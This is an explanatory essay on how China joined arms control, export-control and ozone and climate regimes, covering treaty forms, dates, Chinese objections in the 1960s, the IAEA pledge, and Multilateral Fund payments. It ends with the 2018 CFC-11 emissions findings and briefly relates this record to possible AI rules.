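# How China has joined arms control and environmental regimes, and what the record suggests about AI rules

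## Treaties, export-control clubs and pledges: the basic terms and China's record in dates

The People's Republic of China belonged to very few arms control agreements before the 1980s, and its leaders denounced several of them as tools of the two superpowers. Between 1984 and 2016 it joined the main treaties against the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and those on the ozone layer and the climate. It signed the treaty banning nuclear tests but has not ratified it, and it has stayed out of the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. It also remains outside several groups of states that coordinate export controls on missile, chemical and conventional arms technology, and no agreement limits the size of its nuclear arsenal. Governments are now discussing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), a field in which China and the United States lead. Much of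 the available evidence on whether China would accept and keep such rules comes from its conduct in the older fields.

A regime is a set of agreed rules on one subject that states are expected to follow, whether or not a treaty backs them. Regimes take different legal forms, so the number China has "joined" depends heavily on which forms are counted.

### Treaties, clubs and pledges

A treaty is a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* takes this definition from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and adds that the parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties. A universal treaty, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, is open to any state without a vote by existing members. *Universalization and joining the BWC*, from the UN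 Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), explains that a state joins by completing its own constitutional procedure and then giving a document to one of the three governments that keep the convention's records.

A treaty open to every state can still set unequal terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons. China first tested in October 1964, so it qualifies as a nuclear-weapon state. It must negotiate on disarmament, but the treaty sets no date by which it must disarm.

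An export-control club is an informal group of supplier states. Its members decide by consensus what not to export and which new members to admit, so a single government can keep an applicant out. Each member applies the agreed lists through its own licensing law, but the club's guidelines create no duty under international law. One such club is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrial states founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles.

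A political pledge is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. A government can make one alone, to a single partner, or jointly with many others. A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. States often use the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to be bound, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty, and the United Nations Treaty Collection cites it as an example of one.

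The practical difference is easiest to see in a snapshot from September 1996, when the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, published *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Chinese companies were selling weapons-related goods abroad, and the legal standing of a sale depended on the kind of weapon:

- **Missiles:** Washington had determined in 1991 and again in 1993 that China had transferred parts of the M-11 short-range missile to Pakistan against the MTCR guidelines. Such transfers broke Chinese pledges and US law, in the Service's judgement, but no treaty.
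- **Chemical weapons:** Related sales would have broken no treaty either, because the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force.
- **Biological weapons:** A transfer of agents for a weapons programme would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention.
- **Nuclear technology:** The NPT permits peaceful nuclear trade, and the Service went no further than to say that certain transfers to Pakistan and Iran "may have violated" it.

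China maintained throughout that it had not legally violated any international agreement. On missiles, that claim and the American complaint could both be true.

Chinese and American officials also disagree about what a pledge is worth. Nancy Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, argues that China has historically valued broad declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while the United States has put numerical limits and detailed verification first. She says Beijing sees its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a serious commitment, while Washington finds it much less meaningful. The missile case gives the American side some ground for doubt, since the 1993 determination came only a year after China agreed to abide by the MTCR guidelines. However, this is only one case, and the US government made the finding itself.

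### Signature, ratification and accession

A state usually enters a large treaty in two steps: its representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it. Curtis Bradley's *Treaty Signature* (2011) uses the term "simple signature" for a signature that leaves the state free to ratify or not. The interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify important treaties. The government then deposits a document of ratification with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's official records. The deposit normally establishes the state's consent to the treaty. Some states use the term "acceptance" or "approval" instead of "ratification", with the same legal effect.

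A state that did not sign a treaty can join it by accession, a single step that replaces signature and ratification. The NPT was open for signature only from 1 July 1968 until it entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the US government's depositary list for the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. China could no longer sign in 1992, so it acceded, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that it signed. The error does not change China's duties, because accession binds a state exactly as ratification does.

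A state that signs a treaty without ratifying it is not bound by the treaty's terms but still has some obligations. The main Chinese case is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose first article forbids any nuclear explosion. The United Nations Treaty Collection's depositary record, *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires*, shows that China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature, but gives no ratification date. The ban therefore does not yet bind China. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and for a test ban the plainest example of such an act is a test explosion.

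This interim duty is real but limited. It does not require China to accept inspectors, it leaves room for argument about what would defeat the treaty's purpose, and a state can end it by making clear that it does not intend to ratify. The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states, including China, have ratified it. The depositary record lists 178 ratifications, but nine of the 44 are missing, including those of the United States, Russia and India, so ratification by China alone would not bring the treaty into force. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists it as not in force.

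When states join a treaty, they can also attach a reservation, which excludes or alters the effect of particular provisions for them, or a declaration, which only clarifies how they understand those provisions. China has used both. According to NTI's *China Biological Overview*, it acceded to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 with the stipulation that the convention bound it only in relation to other parties. Its declaration on the test ban left the treaty's obligations unchanged. In it, China supported verification but opposed any abuse of verification rights, such as espionage, that would infringe its sovereignty.

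### Four meanings of "joining"

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, with an annex of treaties "that China has joined". The annex lists the test ban, which China has signed but not ratified, alongside treaties that have bound China for decades. The main text is more precise, referring to over 20 treaties that China has "ratified or signed". Assessing China's commitments means separating four things that can each occur without the others: accepting a principle, taking on a legal duty, complying, and creating domestic law to enforce the rules.

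Accepting a principle binds a state least. China has advocated the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons since it first acquired them, but it has declined the treaty that would have made this principle a duty. It abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on whether to negotiate the treaty, and it took no part in the 2017 talks, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

A treaty legally binds a state once the state has ratified or acceded to it and the treaty is in force for that state. China acceded to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, on 14 June 1991, and the protocol took effect for China only 90 days later, on 12 September.

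Compliance depends on what a state does, and outside evidence of that is often incomplete. In the white paper, China's government says that it "strictly complies" with its treaties, but this is its own assessment. In 1995 China reportedly sold Pakistan ring magnets, a component of the centrifuges that enrich uranium, without international safeguards (the accounting and inspection that show nuclear material has not gone into weapons). The Clinton administration concluded that the sale did not warrant sanctions, but this did not settle whether China had broken the NPT. A state can also show more restraint than the law requires. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, though the test ban is not in force.

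Domestic law matters because a treaty binds the government, while the exporter of a valve or a chemical is usually a company. Without licensing rules, customs checks and penalties, even a willing government may be unable to keep its promise. The white paper's second annex lists China's rules, including an Export Control Law and regulations on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) that took effect in December 2024. According to the white paper, the system also covers missile items, so China has missile controls in its own law while remaining outside the missile club. The text of the law doesn't show whether officials enforce those rules against well-connected firms, which is again a question of compliance.

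### The main regimes and their dates

| Regime | Opened | China joined | Form of commitment | Main term for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 15 Nov 1984 | Accession | Binding only towards other parties |
| Safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency | Bilateral | In force Sept 1989 | Agreement with the agency | China chooses the facilities it offers |
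| Vienna Convention (ozone) | 1985 | 11 Sept 1989 | Accession | No required cuts |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1987 | 14 June 1991 | Accession | Later deadlines; money for compliance |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 9 March 1992 | Accession | Status of nuclear-weapon state |
| UN climate convention | 1992 | 1993 | Ratification | No emission duties of industrial states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | April 1997 | Ratification | Japan must destroy weapons it abandoned in China |
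| Zangger Committee (nuclear exports) | 1971 | 1997 | Club membership | Equal voice under consensus |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 1998 | 2002 | Approval | No emission target |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 2004 | Club membership | Equal voice under consensus |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 2016 | 3 Sept 2016 | Ratification | Each state sets its own target |
| Kigali Amendment (ozone protocol) | 2016 | 17 June 2021 | Acceptance | Later deadlines |
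| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Signed 24 Sept 1996 | Signature only | No entry into force without China |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Not joined | None | None |
| Australia Group (chemical and biological exports) | 1985 | Not a member | Contacts only | None |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Not a member | Pledges to follow guidelines | None |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms exports) | 1996 | Not a member | Contacts only | None |
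| Hague Code of Conduct (ballistic missiles) | 2002 | Not joined | None | None |
| Proliferation Security Initiative (stopping weapons shipments) | 2003 | Not joined | None | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | Not joined | None | None |

The sources for these dates vary in quality. The United Nations is the depositary for the test ban and the Kigali Amendment, and its *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gives the day China accepted the Kigali Amendment. The United States is one of three depositaries of the NPT, and the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) gives China's date. The Montreal Protocol date comes from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. The date for the Biological Weapons Convention and the month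 for the Chemical Weapons Convention come from lists published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, including *In the Nuclear Field*. The export-control clubs have no depositary. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013) lists China as a member of the two nuclear clubs but not of the other three, and the 2025 white paper still describes only "contacts" with those three.

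China joined the older treaties long after they opened but signed the newer ones almost immediately. It joined the NPT 24 years late and the Biological Weapons Convention 12 years late, in both cases accepting a text that other states had written. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in the month that treaty opened, and the test ban and the Paris Agreement on the first day. By the 1990s China was taking part in negotiations before the terms were settled. Signing early has not reliably led to quick ratification. China ratified the Paris Agreement in under five months and the Chemical Weapons Convention in four years, but it has not ratified the test ban after thirty.

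### Great power and developing country

China's place in these regimes matters because it holds three positions that no other state combines. As a permanent member of the UN Security Council, it can veto enforcement, including action on a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention. As a nuclear-weapon state, it keeps an arsenal that the NPT denies to most of its members. It also describes itself as a developing country, and the environmental treaties treat it as one. It is an Article 5 party to the Montreal Protocol, with later deadlines and a claim on the protocol's fund, and a non-Annex I party to the climate convention, without the emission duties of the listed industrial states. Its Article 5 status covers only the mainland. When China took back Hong Kong in 1997, it declared that the Article 5 terms would not apply there, and UNEP's *Ratification declaration notes* record the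 same declaration for Macao two years later. China can therefore bargain both as a power whose absence would weaken a regime and as a poorer state due allowances. In the 2025 white paper, it takes both approaches to military AI, urging prudence on "major countries" in particular and defending every country's right to develop the technology for peaceful purposes.

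## From denunciation to the first memberships, 1963–1988

In the summer of 1963 China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, and the rival government on Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations. On 25 July the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Chinese leaders attacked it within days, and in 1968 they attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Both times they complained that states with nuclear weapons were writing rules to hold down the states without them.

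### The case against the test ban

In September 1963, Premier Zhou Enlai told a visiting Kenyan delegation why China objected to the treaty (*Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)*, Wilson Center, 1963). He said the three powers no longer needed to test in the atmosphere because they already had the essential data. He argued that the treaty left them free to test underground, to go on making and stockpiling weapons, and to pass weapons or technical data to their allies, while a weaker country that signed would give up its chance of a bomb and still face "nuclear blackmail". Zhou also thought that signing silenced governments, and complained that the Soviet Union had not said a word against American underground tests in the month since it signed.

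Zhou overstated the legal effect, since the treaty does not forbid a state to own nuclear weapons or to test its first one underground. But testing underground was much harder for a country building its first bomb. China exploded its first device in the open air in October 1964 and did not test underground until 1969, so the treaty would have severely hindered its weapons program.

China and the United States had no diplomatic relations and exchanged messages through their ambassadors in Warsaw. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) records a session of more than three and a half hours on 7 August, two days after the signing. The Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, called the treaty a "dirty fraud". He also objected to the three powers deciding matters that affected everyone, and insisted that no major international question could be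 settled without China. When the American ambassador, John Cabot, pointed to the treaty's wide acceptance, Wang replied that people wanted to prevent nuclear war, which was different from preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

Peking Review (1963), Beijing's English-language weekly, printed the text of China's counter-proposal, dated 31 July. It called on all states to renounce and destroy nuclear weapons. As first steps they would dismantle every military base on foreign soil, create four nuclear-free zones, stop all trade in nuclear weapons and weapons data, and end all tests, including those underground. Its stated terms went well beyond the treaty. However, the demand to dismantle bases would have mainly affected the United States, which had bases all round China, and the text contained no provision for verification, without which Cabot said disarmament was impossible. China would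 have had to stop its own nuclear programme if the other powers had accepted, but they did not, so it gave up nothing by making the offer.

The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of China's first nuclear test, repeated the charge of fraud. It said China was developing the bomb to "break the nuclear monopoly" and would not have needed to if the powers had agreed to ban nuclear weapons completely. It also promised that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons.

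Evan Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, concludes that China mainly wanted to build its own weapons without constraint and that ideology was secondary. The quarrel with Moscow fits his reading. Beijing had warned the Soviet government not to commit China to refrain from making nuclear weapons, according to an account in the Wilson Center archive. Time's *The Nonsigners* reported the Chinese charge that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had broken a promise to help China make the bomb. Still, ideology shaped what China told others. In an August 1963 statement quoted by Medeiros, the Chinese government welcomed nuclear weapons in as many socialist countries as possible for as long as the "imperialists" refused to ban them.

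China continued to reject the test ban after it had the bomb. In June 1966 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said China would not join the ban or attend any disarmament conference under any circumstances, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*. The newspaper said the American ambassador had asked about a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, in connection with the treaty. It dismissed this as a trick to draw China in, although China itself had championed the idea.

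### The case against the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT on 12 June 1968. The *People's Daily* replied the next day with a commentary, which Peking Review (1968) translated under a headline about a "nuclear fraud". Underneath the abuse, the commentator made several specific objections:

- The United States and the Soviet Union could go on producing nuclear weapons and adding to their nuclear bases, while other states lost the right to develop them for self-defence.
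- The two powers gave no promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none.
- The treaty restricted even the peaceful use of atomic energy.
- The "nuclear protection" offered to members would turn them into protectorates, and its extension to India and other neighbours would help to encircle China.

Some of these complaints were common among non-nuclear governments, and the first was a fairly accurate description of the treaty's central bargain. The commentator did not mention that this bargain favored China, which had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and so would have joined as a nuclear-weapon state and kept its arsenal.

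Military restrictions therefore explain China's refusal in 1968 less well than its refusal in 1963. The NPT would have barred China from helping other states get the bomb, which it was already reluctant to do. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said in 1965 that it was "unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs". Medeiros also cites reports that China turned down Egypt in the late 1960s and Libya in 1970. The drawbacks of joining were political. China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, was hostile to both superpowers, and claimed to speak for the countries that the treaty barred from having nuclear weapons. It stayed out for 24 years, so the treaty's light military restrictions were not enough to persuade it to join.

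Long after Chinese officials dropped the insults, they still held to one part of the argument, that the growth of the superpowers' arsenals (vertical proliferation) caused the spread of nuclear weapons to new states (horizontal proliferation) and so had to stop first. In 1985, Qian Jiadong, China's first disarmament ambassador, still called it "one-sided" to look only at the spread to new states. Medeiros notes that this position was convenient because it placed the main responsibility on Washington and Moscow.

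### Into the UN disarmament bodies, 1971–1983

In October 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The treaties China joined over the next twelve years are relevant to a common suspicion about its early record, that it accepted only rules that required no sacrifice. If that is right, we can learn little from these years about how China responds to a rule that does require one.

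The first step supports the suspicion. According to the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1974), China signed a protocol to the treaty that makes Latin America a nuclear-free zone in August 1973 and ratified it in June 1974. Under the protocol, nuclear powers agree to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. China had no nuclear weapons in the region, had already promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and had proposed a Latin American zone in 1963. Joining also let China claim a better record than the Soviet Union, which did not sign until 1978 or ratify until January 1979, after the other four nuclear powers, according to the Dutch government's *Additional Protocol II to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

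China took the same step in the South Pacific. It signed two protocols to the region's nuclear-free zone treaty in February 1987 and ratified them in October 1988, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008). One protocol forbids nuclear threats against the zone's members, and the other forbids tests inside it. China tested in its own western desert, outside the zone. The United States, Britain and France, which had more at stake in the Pacific, did not sign until 1996.

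The UN held its first special session on disarmament from 23 May to 30 June 1978. The US General Accounting Office's *United Nations Special Session on Disarmament* counted 149 states there, including China and France, neither of which had taken an active part in recent disarmament conferences. China used the session to denounce the superpowers, proposing changes that would have opened the final declaration with the charge that they "are energetically expanding their arms" (United Nations, *Amendments to section II (Declaration) of the draft Final Document*, 1978).

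The session did give China something it could use, a new main negotiating body in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union had jointly chaired the old one, but the new Committee on Disarmament, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament, had a rotating chair and decided by consensus. China took its seat in 1980 with a delegation led by Zhang Wenjin, a vice-minister for foreign affairs, according to the United Nations record of the opening meeting. Because China could block any text it disliked, the seat gave it influence without imposing obligations. The CIA's *China at the UN*, written before the second special session of 1982, described Beijing as "highly skeptical" about the value of disarmament negotiations. It predicted that China would use the subject to set itself apart from the superpowers and win favour in the Third World.

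China then signed the convention on inhumane weapons in 1981 and ratified it in 1982. The convention restricts landmines, booby traps and incendiary weapons, and bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. In its original form it covered wars between states and had no inspectors, so China could keep its large stocks of mines. At the end of 1983 China acceded to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit or build military bases on the Moon. China had no such weapons or bases, and joining gave it a legal basis for criticising American and Soviet military plans in space.

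### The atomic energy agency and the export pledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear power and runs the safeguards that check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. In December 1971 its governing board recognised Beijing as China's only representative, and Taiwan lost its membership. Beijing did not apply to join until 1983. The member states approved the application that October, and China's membership began on 1 January 1984.

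Economic need had changed China's calculation. Deng Xiaoping, the country's paramount leader, planned to quadruple national output in twenty years, but power shortages were already leaving factories idle. Medeiros reports a target of 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, which China could not reach alone because it lacked the designs and manufacturing skill. The nuclear industry employed 100,000 to 150,000 people and had been built almost entirely for weapons. The state had told it to move from 80 per cent military work to 80 per cent civilian. The industry needed foreign reactors and training to do that, and foreign suppliers wanted assurances first. The United States had suspended talks on a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1982 over China's exports.

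Joining the IAEA required little of a state with nuclear weapons. But at the time of entry Chinese officials also made a more demanding pledge that all nuclear exports would be for peaceful purposes, that all would come under IAEA safeguards, and that no buyer could pass them on without Chinese consent. China had refused these terms in 1982, and they affected exports it was already making. In the early 1980s Chinese firms sold Argentina uranium in several forms and heavy water, which some reactors need. They also sold South Africa, which had a weapons programme, 60 tonnes of heavy water and enriched uranium. Medeiros says none of this was under safeguards.

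Unlike the Latin American protocol or the Geneva seat, the pledge therefore required China to change what it was doing. There is some evidence that it did. China's nuclear agreements with Brazil and Argentina in late 1984 and early 1985 required safeguards on everything supplied and barred retransfer without permission. Medeiros takes this as a sign that China recognized safeguards as a condition of nuclear commerce.

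There are also reasons for doubt. China had no government controls on nuclear exports in these years, and its nuclear firms had strong incentives to sell. Medeiros reports that China sold India 130 to 250 tonnes of unsafeguarded heavy water between 1982 and 1987, a period that extends past the pledge, though he does not say how much was delivered after it. China's help to Pakistan's weapons programme also continued to trouble American officials. China had agreed to a real sacrifice but made only part of it.

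China's language changed too. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang told his hosts at the White House that "we do not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation". The *People's Daily* printed the statement, and Chinese diplomats confirmed privately that China had dropped its old support for selective proliferation. But China would not sign the NPT. Medeiros thinks that Deng, who was consolidating his power and pushing a contested economic reform, could not risk so open a break with Mao's policy. China could change its position more quietly by joining a technical agency, because joining the NPT would have meant retracting its denunciation of the treaty as an instrument of domination.

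In 1985 China offered to put some of its civilian nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards. China and the agency signed an agreement in September 1988, and it took effect on 18 September 1989, according to the IAEA. Non-nuclear members of the NPT must place all their nuclear material under safeguards. China instead lists the plants it is willing to open, leaving out military sites, and the agency chooses which of the listed plants to inspect. The other four nuclear powers had already made similar agreements.

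Medeiros describes the offer as "cost-free" and suggests that China meant it to narrow the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states. "Cost-free" is accurate for the weapons programme. But a government that guarded its sovereignty closely had agreed to let foreign inspectors into Chinese nuclear plants, and its engineers would have to keep accounts of nuclear material to an international standard.

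### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, to which China acceded in November 1984, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In its accession statement, China criticized the lack of verification, the absence of an express ban on using such weapons, and the weakness of the sanctions. The criticism was sound, and many other governments shared it. But without verification, China also had no duty to open its laboratories to anyone, and it could use its Security Council veto to block action on a complaint.

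How much the Biological Weapons Convention required China to give up when it joined in 1984 is disputed. China says that it has never had an offensive biological programme, in which case it had nothing to give up. In its compliance reports of the 1990s, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that China had such a programme before 1984 and probably kept it afterwards. If that is correct, the convention required a major change that China did not make. The published reports gave no evidence that outsiders could check, and the convention provided no means of settling the question.

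The Chinese Foreign Ministry maintains that China has "strictly observed" the convention and has filed yearly declarations on laboratories and research since 1988, though the Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists them only from 1989. Members introduced the declarations to build confidence, but each government writes its own, and no one inspects the sites to confirm them. American officials said China's declarations had not removed their concerns.

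### The end of atmospheric testing

In March 1986 Zhao Ziyang announced that China would no longer test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Its last atmospheric test was in October 1980, and it had been testing underground since 1969, so the promise confirmed a practice more than five years old. It was a political pledge without inspection, and China could still test and improve its weapons underground.

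China now followed the main rule of the treaty it had called a fraud because it could do without atmospheric tests. Zhou Enlai had given the Kenyans much the same reason for the three powers' restraint in 1963. China never joined the treaty. By making a pledge instead, it avoided reversing its 1963 verdict or accepting a text it had no part in writing, and it remained free to withdraw its promise without breaking a treaty.

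## The ozone treaty and the fund that paid for compliance, 1987 to today

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that fast-growing Chinese industries used, so joining it would have cost China's economy much more than the arms control agreements it joined in the 1980s, which cost almost nothing. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cool refrigerators and expand plastic into insulating foam, and halons put out fires. Both destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The original protocol required its members to halve their use of CFCs and freeze their use of halons. China stayed out for almost four years and joined after the members had agreed to pay for its compliance.

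### Why China stayed out

China had done little to deplete the ozone layer. When the protocol opened for signature, developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of its CFCs, according to earlier studies cited in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). But China was building up its own industry and had twelve CFC factories by 1989. Household refrigerators and foams became two of its fastest-growing sectors. Pfluger quotes a spokesman for China's environment agency who accepted that a fifth of the people harmed by a damaged ozone layer would be Chinese, but said "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would keep making the chemicals.

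The protocol already let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals a head each year delay its cuts by ten years. For China's 1.1 billion people, that ceiling came to about 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of the world's yearly CFC output in the early 1970s. China therefore had ample room to increase its use for a decade, but afterwards it would have to replace the chemicals in newly built factories, and the 1987 text did not firmly promise money or technology for doing so.

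Chinese ministries disagreed about whether to join the ozone treaty. Zhao and Ortolano (2003), in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reconstruct the debate partly from interviews with officials. The State Planning Commission opposed membership because it thought China lacked the money and skill to switch to substitutes and feared slower growth. The Ministry of Chemical Industry expected new plants to close and imported substitutes to take their market. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers, wanted to join so that those companies could export. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid to developing countries.

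The Ministry of Light Industry's concern came from Article 4, which restricts trade with states outside the treaty. The restrictions, as members revised them in 1990, came in stages:

- From January 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members.
- From January 1993, they had to ban exports of those chemicals to non-members.
- By January 1992, they had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those products from non-members.
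- By January 1994, they had to decide whether a ban on products made with the chemicals, but not containing them, was feasible.

The treaty's trade restrictions threatened China as a buyer as well as a seller. Imports met 40 per cent of its CFC use in 1991, so the ban on exports to non-members would have cut off much of its supply of chemicals it wanted to keep using. The treaty exempted non-members that met its limits and reported their data, so a country could not use the exemption to avoid the limits.

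### The London bargain

At the treaty members' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, China's delegates proposed an international fund for protecting the ozone layer and help for developing countries in obtaining new technology. India pressed for the same things. Both governments argued that the rich countries had caused most of the damage and should bear most of the cost. According to Pfluger, China initially held that industrialised countries should finance the entire fund and supply substitutes free of charge.

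Developing countries had a strong bargaining position. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the world's 1986 CFC output even if all four kept to the protocol's rules for developing countries. The rich members could have closed their own CFC plants and still seen the ozone layer deteriorate.

The members settled the terms in London on 27–29 June 1990, tightening the treaty from a partial cut to a complete phase-out of CFCs and halons. Developing countries had to finish by 2010 under the ten-year delay. In return, the richer members would pay into a Multilateral Fund, in shares based on the scale used for United Nations dues, as the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* sets out. The money had to come on top of existing aid.

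China and India also obtained a say in how the Fund was run. Developed and developing countries have balanced representation on the Executive Committee that oversees spending. The full membership decides the Fund's overall policy and budget by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Neither group can therefore dictate the conditions attached to funding or the amount donors pay, despite the donors' money and the recipients' greater numbers.

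The amendment also states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the promised finance and technology. If a country has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate, it may notify the Secretariat. The other members then cannot start the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to consider the case.

The promise on technology was weaker. Members undertook only to take "every practicable step" towards transfers on fair terms, though Pfluger describes this as a requirement to transfer the best available substitutes. Many of the substitutes belonged to private companies, and governments could not simply order them to share.

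China deposited its accession to the amended protocol on 14 June 1991, five days before the members met in Nairobi. The head of the UN Environment Programme told them that China's entry meant raising the Fund to $200 million for 1991–1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). The Fund had received only $12.7 million by then, so China had committed itself before most of the money arrived, although the ten-year delay meant it did not yet have to cut anything.

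### What the Fund pays for

The Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. An incremental cost is what a factory spends to give up a controlled chemical, minus what it would have spent anyway. For example, a factory that makes 100,000 refrigerators a year might switch from CFCs to substitutes. The figures here are invented and assume that the Fund agrees to cover two years of higher running costs.

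| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment for foam and refrigerant | $1,200,000 |
| Less worn-out machines the factory would have replaced anyway | −$300,000 |
| Dearer chemicals, at $2 a refrigerator for two years | +$400,000 |
| Less savings from using smaller quantities, over two years | −$50,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,250,000 |

The factory would receive $1.25 million and pay for its ordinary replacements itself. In principle the owner is no worse off for complying and makes no profit from the grant. But much depends on the extra cost that is "agreed", because the applicant has a reason to overstate it and the Fund has a reason to dispute the claim.

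### What China received and phased out

To get money from the Fund, a country had to submit a national programme, set up an office to run it and report its data every year. China's State Council approved the country's programme in January 1993, and the Fund's Executive Committee approved it two months later.

China soon became the Fund's largest recipient. By May 1997 the Fund had allocated about $570 million, almost $150 million (26 per cent) of it to China, according to the US government review *International Environment*. The World Bank's *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ* records a $350 million project that the Bank's board approved in November 1997. In 2011 China received $265 million to reduce its use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs and do less damage to ozone, according to *China receives 265 million USD from the Multilateral Fund*, by the refrigeration institute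 IIR. In 2013 the Fund agreed to a plan of up to $385 million to end China's HCFC production over 17 years, according to Sun and Ferris's *The Kigali Amendment's and China's Critical Roles in Evolving the Montreal Protocol* (2018).

These sums can't be added into a reliable total, because they mix the Fund's own approvals with World Bank projects that the Fund financed, and some are ceilings that China could draw only in stages. UNEP (2013) announced that, under the 2013 plan, the Fund would verify China's progress before releasing more money and would deduct any interest China earned on earlier payments.

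China missed the voluntary targets it had set for 1996, the year it became the world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals. Until then it had applied for grants factory by factory, but it now moved to plans for whole industries, beginning with halons in 1998. Under these plans, each year's payment depended on meeting that year's target. Zhao and Ortolano report that China met its first binding limit, a freeze on CFCs in 1999. The World Bank (2013) credits its projects with phasing out over 219,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals in China in twenty years, and says that China closed its CFC and halon plants nearly three years early.

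China's environment ministry claims that the country had cut ozone-depleting substances by 628,000 tonnes by 2024, half of the reduction by all developing countries. The state newspaper China Daily reported the claim in *Nation leads in reducing ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2025). The total is larger than the 510,094 tonnes that the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives for all the countries the Fund has helped since 1991. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the Fund weights each tonne by the harm it does to ozone, while the ministry apparently counts unweighted tonnes. For the same reason, the Fund's figure cannot be used to confirm the ministry's.

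### The CFC-11 emissions

The strongest evidence against China's record came from measurements of the air. CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam, stays in the atmosphere for decades and disappears at a fairly predictable rate, so scientists can estimate current emissions from its concentration. In May 2018, scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and European universities reported in Nature that since 2013 the concentration had been falling only about half as fast as in 2002–2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

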